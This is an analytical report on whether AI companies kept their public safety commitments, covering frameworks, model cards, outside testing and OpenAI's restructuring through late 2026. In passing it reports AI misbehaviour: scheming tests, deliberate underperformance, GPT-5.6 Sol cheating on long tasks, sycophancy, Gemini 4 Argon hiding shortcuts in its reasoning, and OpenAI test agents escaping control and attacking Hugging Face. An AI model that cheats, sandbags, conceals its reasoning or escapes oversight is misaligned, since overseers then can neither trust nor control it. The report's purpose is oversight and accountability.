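- It no longer covers persuasion, such as the use of AI for political manipulation. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI replied that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. One outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.
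- It no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models in general. OpenAI would adapt its tests to the access users will have, and fine-tune a model if it planned to release the weights. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.
- It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw a race to the bottom. OpenAI attached conditions: it must announce the change, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and remain more protective than the rival.

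The third criticism seems weaker than the other two. Outsiders can look for a public announcement, and OpenAI could have relaxed its standards silently under a vaguer policy. Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously stopped at "medium." That comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, while the new thresholds are based on what the model can do before them.

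The framework also contains new promises on disclosure and outside review, which vary considerably in strength. For major deployments, OpenAI "will release" the scope of its testing, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead, subject to redaction. It will work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible," so an evaluator whom OpenAI never calls could not show that it had broken this promise. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework* had at least assigned staff to coordinate third-party auditing.

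### "Explore more opportunities": who tested the models

Under the September 2024 recommendation on outside review, OpenAI "will explore more opportunities for independent testing" and lead the push for industry-wide safety standards. As in Larkspur's first promise, the word "explore" makes the commitment almost impossible to break. OpenAI gave examples of work under way, including agreements with the US and British government AI safety institutes, but it named no future model that outsiders would test.

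OpenAI nevertheless arranged substantial outside testing. By February 2025, the government institutes had tested o1 and an earlier preview of it, and OpenAI had invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Outside testers examined how well GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory experiments and hack into systems. They also tested for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions.

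In November 2025 OpenAI described the access it gives outsiders for these tests. By default, they get models and information that are meant to be public or ready for customers. For some GPT-5 tests, OpenAI also provided early copies and versions without safeguards, shared selected results from its own evaluations, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Access to the chain of thought is valuable because a model that deliberately does badly on a test may reveal that in its reasoning but not in its answers.

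OpenAI changed its procedure for retraining gpt-oss in response to recommendations from outside reviewers. It published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It also wrote that outside assessments had shaped its release decisions, but gave no example of a release it had postponed because of one.

Outside testing continued into 2026. In June, METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, and got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The finding is unflattering to the model, so it's some evidence that testers can publish awkward results.

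### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. None of the five recommendations required this.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mainly by having a version of Claude play users in thousands of invented situations (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Another Claude model scored the responses, usually without knowing which model it was judging. The researchers judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's own models, but they were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. When background instructions encouraged it, these two models helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks and make bombs or drugs, often after a simple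 direct request. Every model except o3 also showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which in bad cases meant encouraging apparent delusions.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and in one test they protected a secret password every time, as o3 did. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time. These refusals prevented many errors but made the models less useful. OpenAI's models refused less often but gave more made-up answers. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

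Neither company treated the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better than the other's, and Anthropic's tools put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, with GPT-4o and o3 making clear errors using software tools in about 6% of conversations. The companies also relaxed some of their external filters for the tests, so a harmful answer in testing might not have reached an ordinary ChatGPT user.

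The results for GPT-4.1 are the most relevant to OpenAI's transparency promises. OpenAI had declined to write a system card for this model because it wasn't at the frontier, and researchers at its rival Anthropic then found it unusually willing to help with serious crimes. So even a model that isn't the company's most capable can raise safety concerns worth publishing. The exercise was limited as a form of outside review because all of the models were already public, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Bowman and colleagues expected such joint efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising, and thought that publishing the tests for anyone to use would often work better.

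### The verdicts

The promises from May and September 2024 come first in the table, followed by the firmer one that OpenAI made in April 2025.

| Clause | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an update on adopted recommendations after the 90-day review | Summary published on 16 September 2024 | Kept |
| Make the committee independent, with authority to delay releases | Kolter became chair and Altman left; Kolter confirmed the power in 2025, but no use of it is publicly known | Kept |
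| Brief the committee on safety tests for major releases | OpenAI reported a review of o1; it publishes no record of briefings that would reveal a missed one | Too vague to judge |
| Expand security staffing and "carefully evaluate" a centre for sharing threat information | No targets or dates | Too vague to judge |
| "Look for more ways" to share safety work | New results hub and many system cards; Deep Research card late, none for GPT-4.1 | Too vague to judge |
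| "Explore more opportunities" for independent testing | Government and private tests, deeper access for GPT-5, exchange with Anthropic | Too vague to judge |
| Lead the push for industry-wide safety standards | No stated measure of leading | Too vague to judge |
| Establish an integrated framework that the committee approves | New Preparedness Framework in April 2025, with no recorded committee approval | Partly kept |
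| Publish findings "with each frontier model release" (April 2025) | Cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5; OpenAI decides what counts as frontier | Kept for these three models |

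## Google, Meta and xAI: safety reports after reorganisations

In May 2024, within days of OpenAI closing its Superalignment team, Google, Meta and xAI signed a set of safety promises at an AI summit in Seoul, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta have both reorganised their safety staff since 2023, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. All three companies have published safety documents that were late or contained little. Nobody has shown that the reorganisations caused these lapses, and some of the dates are evidence against it.

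### What the companies signed in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, with sixteen companies as signatories. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets one firm deadline: each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below it. If a company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also agreed that "it should be possible to assess" whether a company had crossed one of its thresholds, which may mean that outsiders should be able to make that assessment.

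The Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting. Companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out the commitments, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also affirmed that they would report their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The text doesn't require companies to publish safety results at launch, though that would be a sensible standard. Obsolete, which criticised OpenAI's late Deep Research system card, read the text as including that requirement.

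Companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company that involves no outsiders can therefore keep the promise by saying so, but not by staying silent. The text leaves open whether a company must name its testers and whether it must give a new explanation for each model.

These commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. A company that trails the leaders may therefore have no obligations, as under the White House wording of July 2023.

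The signatories did not set up a body to monitor them, so campaign groups and researchers did the monitoring. By December 2025, METR had listed published frameworks from ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Google, Meta and xAI were among the ten, so the complaints against them are about how late they published and how much they left out.

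### Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

In April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit, Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division into Google DeepMind, saying this would bring them closer to the people who build its models. Google published the first version of its safety framework on 17 May, four days before it signed the Seoul commitments, and so met their only firm deadline months early. It revised the framework on 4 February 2025.

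Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no model card. It said that the model beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", which would make it hard to argue that the model wasn't at the frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the omission as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google told them that a report was forthcoming.

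According to TIME's later reconstruction, Google opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, within about a week of the release. Google published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. News reports differ on whether the card was six or eight pages long, and it had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google expanded it to 17 pages, adding results from specific evaluations. These showed "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. A longer technical report followed in late June.

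For 34 days, a very large number of people could use the model while outsiders had no detailed safety results to examine. That gap is serious if Google hadn't finished its tests, but much less so if it had finished them and was slow to write them up. When the first card came out, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune that the missing results suggested Google had not completed its testing. He also said Google might have adopted a new policy of holding back results until a model had left its "preview" stage.

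### Google's "experimental" releases

Google's explanation was close to Bankston's second guess. On 3 April 2025 Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said such releases let Google put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the model's production launch.

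Waiting to publish a card makes some sense when a company expects to change the model within weeks, because the card would describe a version about to be replaced. Critics complained when OpenAI published test results for versions that differed from the ones customers got. But a release to every free user isn't limited in any ordinary sense. When announcing that step, Google said it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap."

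By Doshi's account, Google did not have to publish the model card until the production launch, which is a narrowed reading of the promise. Google published the card while it was still calling the model a preview, so it was early under its own reading but three weeks late under the ordinary one. OpenAI did something similar that same month when it decided that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Both companies could say they had kept their promises because they had also decided what the promises covered. In one respect this is worse than a delay, because a company can use the same reading for its next model.

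### Who tested it?

In the card of 28 April, Google also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and it did not answer when a reporter asked whether it had shared the model with governments. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, compiled a timeline and found that Google did not name the testers in any further report up to June. The group argued that Google had "explicitly violated" its promise to explhow outsiders are involved, and had violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before release.

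On 29 August 2025 PauseAI published an open letter on the subject from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They asked Google for three changes:

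- It should treat a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, whatever label the company gives the release.
- It should publish safety evaluations on a set timeline for every future model.
- It should name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outsiders rigorously checked its models. It also finally named outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro: the UK AI Security Institute and the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, Google had given the institute access only after releasing the model on 25 March.

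The parliamentarians' complaint about Google's silence was stronger than their complaint about timing. Neither the Seoul text nor the 2023 White House commitments set a publication date, and the Seoul text doesn't require companies to let governments test models before release. It asks them to consider outside results only "as appropriate". But Google had promised to explain outsiders' role, and it took five months and a public letter to get their names. PauseAI's word "explicitly" slightly overstates this promise, since the text doesn't clearly require an explanation for each model. Still, Google explained little when it declined to answer a direct question about whether governments had tested its model.

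Google was not the worst offender at the time. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group chose Google partly because DeepMind is headquartered in London, and that it was also concerned about other companies.

### Google's practice by late 2026

The letter did not settle when a new model needs a new card. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, and said that the earlier model's safety evaluations applied. When pressed, it said it had also run further tests, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model, which would mean users had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed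 to tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible, but it rests on the timing of the two releases, not on an admission by Google.

A larger reorganisation began on 5 August 2026, when Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September and join the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

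That reverses the reasoning Google gave in 2024, when it wanted responsibility staff near the model builders. There is a case for closer contact between safety and policy staff, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had recommended better coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team. But coordination doesn't require safety staff to report to the people who manage the company's relations with governments.

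Google's next release shows no sign that the move weakened its safety reporting. On 30 September 2026 Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release (The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*). It published its account of the model's safety on 13 October, so the first outside users had the model for about two weeks before the public could see the results. Google had also promised those users a version without the usual cybersecurity restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. But a trial with vetted specialists fits the word "limited" much better than the 2025 release did.

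The safety documents were also far longer. Argon has a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on independent external testing and further sections on it for each of three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The day before the safety report came out, a British minister confirmed that the AI Security Institute was testing Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In 2025, it took months to learn as much about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

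Length proves little by itself, but some of the content is unflattering to Google. The company could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several of its danger thresholds, including those for serious help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also describes a training mistake that an outsider would have had no way of discovering. Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

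Zvi Mowshowitz's long review of the documents, *Gemini 4 Argon*, welcomed the amount of detail but found much of it frustrating. He often couldn't tell what a score meant. He also found that Google switched between older models for its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. Like its main rivals, Google increasingly runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement about risk. Mowshowitz thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only pretends to have one. Outside readers can't easily tell from the report which kind of company Google is.

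Google attributed the expansion to rapidly advancing capabilities and said that managing the risks requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public." It did not credit the reorganisation, and there is no reason to think the reorganisation was responsible, since much of the testing must have taken place before or during the team's move. There is similarly no clear reason to blame the 2024 move for the earlier lapse. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro eleven months after that move, and its only explanation for the missing card was its policy on experimental releases.

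### Meta

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds its generative AI products. Meta argued that safety work should happen throughout the company, and OpenAI made the same argument six months later.

Meta met the Seoul deadline by publishing its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta committed not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold until it had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one that reached "critical".

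The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, compared the signatories' frameworks with the Seoul text that February. It concluded that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, fell short of meeting "every component" of the promise. A company that delivered all but one component would fail this test, but the companies had signed up to all of them, so Meta's promise counts as partly kept.

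Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Nolan found its model card about as brief and short on detail as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety researchers also criticised it. Nolan's article includes no explanation from Meta. Meta published the card without a long delay and did not claim that the release was only an experiment.

Meta let people download Llama 4's weights, so outsiders can test the model as much as they like without asking permission. This makes Meta's thin model card less of an obstacle than Google's silence. But Meta can't take the model back if testers find something alarming, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can quickly add a safeguard. Outside testing before release therefore matters more for downloadable models.

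Meta created its Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of Scale AI, in charge. This was almost three months after Llama 4's release, so the new division can't be responsible for that model's thin card. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team 17 months before the release, but it still produced its framework on time in between. A dedicated team might have insisted on a better card, but no public evidence shows that it would have.

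The evidence since then is mostly indirect. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment. Half of the indicators in that domain concern outside scrutiny, so Meta would probably have scored higher if its outside testing were strong. But the grade covers the whole domain and doesn't show which indicators lowered it.

Neither Meta nor Google has been keen to see such promises become law. Both appeared before a committee of the British parliament on 13 October 2026, the day Google published its account of Argon. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI told the committee that voluntary commitments were not enough and that at least some rules should be mandatory. When asked whether he agreed, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed out that Britain already had regulators for individual sectors.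 Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) treated both answers as refusals to back binding rules. At the same hearing, the head of the AI Security Institute conceded that it could not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave itself a clearer deadline than Google or Meta ever did, and then missed it. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. According to Model Republic, the draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI said that a finished version would follow by 10 May.

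The Midas Project noticed that xAI had published nothing by that date. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported its finding within days. Because xAI had promised to publish a specific document by a set date, a small watchdog with no inside access could establish the breach without interpreting words like "frontier" or "experimental".

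In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, again without a safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote on X that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish any results. Unpublished tests are better than none, but people outside the company could not use them to judge whether the release was safe.

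The two missing documents, xAI's framework and the Grok 4 model card, are both dated 20 August 2025. The framework's date is 102 days after xAI's own deadline. Model Republic describes the framework as six months late because it counts from the Paris summit, when the Seoul promise fell due. The card's date is six weeks after Grok 4's launch, but TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI had yet to release any safety report for the model. Either TIME missed the card or xAI put it online later than its date suggests.

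xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contained results that users would have had good reason to want in July. It describes the model's biology capabilities as the area of highest concern because they were at expert level and significantly exceeded the human baselines. xAI had not tested for nuclear or radiological risks, which it considered low because of existing controls on those weapons. Third-party tests found that Grok 4 was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. The card also describes extra safety instructions that xAI had given the model "as of this writing", so a reader in August couldn't tell whether they had been in place on launch day.

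The finished framework was a real improvement on the draft, and Model Republic credits it with a clear risk threshold. But the document introduces its thresholds, metrics and procedures as ones "that xAI may utilize" to manage risk (xAI (2025)), which does not commit the company to using them. When a document is months late, critics tend to overlook this kind of weakness because they are inclined to treat publication as enough.

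xAI has since revised the framework at least twice. The version of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI (xAI (2025)), so from then on a legal duty stood behind some of what had been voluntary. That makes xAI's later publications weaker evidence about whether it keeps its promises, since it had another reason to publish.

SpaceX bought xAI just over a month later, but xAI continued to publish safety documents. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated 7 April 2026, and a new version of the framework took effect on 30 June, still in the name of "xAI LLC" (xAI (2026)). xAI fell to an F in the Future of Life Institute's index over roughly the same period, but the index had also changed, so the lower grade doesn't show what effect the merger had. The lapses that are easiest to prove, the missed deadline and the late card for Grok 4, came before SpaceX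 took over.

### Promised and actual dates

Most of these promises had no deadline, so the table gives the model's release date instead. Without a deadline, it is hard to call a late report a broken promise. But a report is much less useful if it is published after the public has been using the model for weeks, so "partly kept" seems fair in those cases.

| Company and promise | Due | What it did | Problem | Verdict |
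|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: safety framework | Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 | First version 17 May 2024, revised 4 February 2025 | None on timing | Kept |
| Google: report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date; model released 25 March 2025 | Short card 16 April, test results 28 April | Lateness, which Google defended with a narrowed reading of "release" | Partly kept |
| Google: explain outsiders' role in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro | No date | Mentioned unnamed testers 28 April, gave names in August 2025 | Silence | Partly kept |
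| Google: report on Gemini 4 Argon | No date; limited release 30 September 2026 | Safety account 13 October 2026, with a 217-page report | Two-week gap for vetted users | Kept |
| Meta: safety framework | Paris summit | Published 3 February 2025 | On time, but incomplete according to the Midas Project | Partly kept |
| Meta: report on Llama 4 | No date; model released April 2025 | Brief model card | Little detail | Partly kept |
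| xAI: safety framework | Paris summit | Draft in February 2025, full version dated 20 August | Lateness | Partly kept |
| xAI: finished framework | 10 May 2025, its own deadline | Dated 20 August 2025 | Lateness of 102 days | Partly kept |
| xAI: report on Grok 4 | No date; model released July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | Lateness of about six weeks | Partly kept |

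## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its promises to two attorneys general

xAI faced little worse than criticism when it missed its own deadline in 2025. That October OpenAI made a more binding set of promises to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who in return agreed not to oppose a change in its legal form. The terms put a board committee's power over model releases on a firm legal footing. They do much less for outsiders, because most of what OpenAI has to disclose goes to the two states.

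### Why two states had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped investors' profits. According to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, investors put in another $6.6 billion in late 2024, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI removed the cap and became a more ordinary business.

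A nonprofit holds its assets for a charitable purpose, so its directors can't simply hand the business to investors. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. For OpenAI that is "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. This includes OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

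Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion, as reported in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California. Critics say it's full of holes* (2025). The foundation also appoints and can remove the company's directors.

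As a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group can earn unlimited profits for its shareholders. Directors of such a corporation normally have wide discretion in weighing profit against the public purpose, so under the legal form alone, a board could accept some extra risk to launch earlier. The attorneys general negotiated terms that prohibit OpenAI Group's board from doing so.

### The safety terms

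The California Attorney General's Office set out its terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, a 28-paragraph agreement dated 27 October. Delaware's terms are nearly the same and are in a Statement of No Objection.

Under the most important term, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest." For example, if a rival were about to launch a similar model, the directors could not consider lost sales when deciding whether to spend another month on tests. However, the memorandum doesn't define a safety and security issue, so commercial considerations could still influence the decision if executives treated the length of testing as a scheduling matter.

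The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in 2024, stays with the nonprofit. Its authority originally came from a board resolution of 15 September 2024, and the memorandum adds a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the risk thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

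The memorandum is less explicit about what the committee can stop before release. The committee can review how the company develops models and require safeguards, but the strongest measure the text names is halting a release. That measure did not apply when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack happened during testing and there was no release to halt.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, so the role gives him no duty to shareholders. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives all the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on safety.

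Most of his colleagues have no such separation. The memorandum required only one more director to serve solely on the nonprofit's board, within a year. The rest can sit on both boards if they take annual training on their duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That control lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up.

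### What the states learn and what the public learns

OpenAI owes the states a good deal of information:

- California gets a copy of the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, and of any material amendment to it.
- California also gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change in the company's mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
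- Directors from the nonprofit must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year and senior company staff four times a year, with "timely information" beforehand on operations and progress toward the mission.
- Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

These are mostly rights to be told. Neither state gets an explicit veto, although 21 days would give Bonta time to go to court.

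OpenAI must make two disclosures to the public: its Charter, which is a statement of principles, and "fully public reports at least annually" that demonstrate progress toward its mission. The reports don't have to include test results, incidents or the number of releases the committee has delayed. A report about charitable grants and medical research might well satisfy the wording.

The memorandum doesn't commit OpenAI to outside review either. Bonta may hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to examine the corporate changes that require 21 days' notice, and he gets no right to have anyone test a model.

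### Who can enforce the terms

OpenAI can't end the memorandum without California's written consent, so its promises are harder to withdraw than if it had made them in a blog post. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where a judge would have to choose the remedy for a breach because the memorandum sets no fine. Bonta agreed not to object only if OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had misled him, he could argue that he was no longer bound by that agreement.

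In its November 2025 assessment of the deal, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quoted Jennings as saying of her office, "we are not shy to go into the courtroom". The agreement gives groups like this one no role in enforcing it, so they can only press the attorneys general to act. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the deal because of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman.

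An attorney general is a much stronger check on a company than a watchdog group, but California has some economic reason to be lenient with OpenAI. The memorandum's opening pages emphasize OpenAI's jobs and taxes, and its first term commits the company to keeping its headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

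### What outsiders can see of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed 20 of the commitments. It marked five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant" because there was no public evidence either way. For example, outsiders don't know how often OpenAI's directors meet Bonta's staff. The contract behind the committee's approval right and the board resolution that first defined the committee's powers are also unpublished.

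The best evidence about the committee is Kolter's testimony in Musk's case in May 2026, which the public heard only because Musk had sued. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. In a November 2025 interview, he had declined to say whether the committee had ever delayed a release. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever executives bring it, though it isn't public which models it delayed or why.

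Not For Private Gain's harshest criticism is about staffing. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the people and resources its mission reasonably requires, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The coalition found no public sign that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His testimony is somewhat at odds with the agreement, which makes the nonprofit's committee the final check on releases.

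OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the terms, but OpenAI did what it had promised.

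| Term | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Committee stays with the nonprofit, under a chair who is not on the company's board | Kolter still held the post in September 2026 | Kept |
| Committee can halt releases | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay | Kept |
| Company's charter makes the mission the only consideration in safety decisions | The charter contains the clause; the directors' reasoning is not public | Kept, as far as the charter goes |
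| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | Kept |
| Public report at least once a year | None by September 2026, before the first was due | No verdict: the evidence predates the deadline |
| Approval right set out in a contract, with a copy to California | Neither side has published the contract | No verdict: only California can check |

### The word "safely"

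OpenAI's 2023 mission statement described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." A scholar of nonprofit accountability pointed out in The Conversation that the version in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 omitted "safely." The filing became public in November 2025, just after OpenAI restructured, and critics have often treated the deletion as part of the restructuring.

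The change to the mission summary in OpenAI's tax form probably has little legal effect. OpenAI maintains in the memorandum that its mission is still the one in its certificate of incorporation, and Delaware describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. The attorneys general would enforce that mission, not the summary. Still, OpenAI chose the summary's wording, and it is reasonable to read the change as a sign of what the company wanted to emphasise.

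### California sues

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He was the first state attorney general to sue over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisance. Under the first, California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it had removed safeguards from them and had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Under the second, the state argues that the testing itself endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

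No court had tested these allegations when Bonta filed, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) noted. OpenAI had already acknowledged the central event, the attack on Hugging Face, but it disputes the state's account of the company's conduct.

California alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes a public statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office's announcement described at least 80 "cyber incidents". These may not all have been cyberattacks, because a loss of control could be anything from an agent briefly using a forbidden tool to one breaking into another company. OpenAI's admission would be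 strong evidence about the number, but the public has only the state's description of it.

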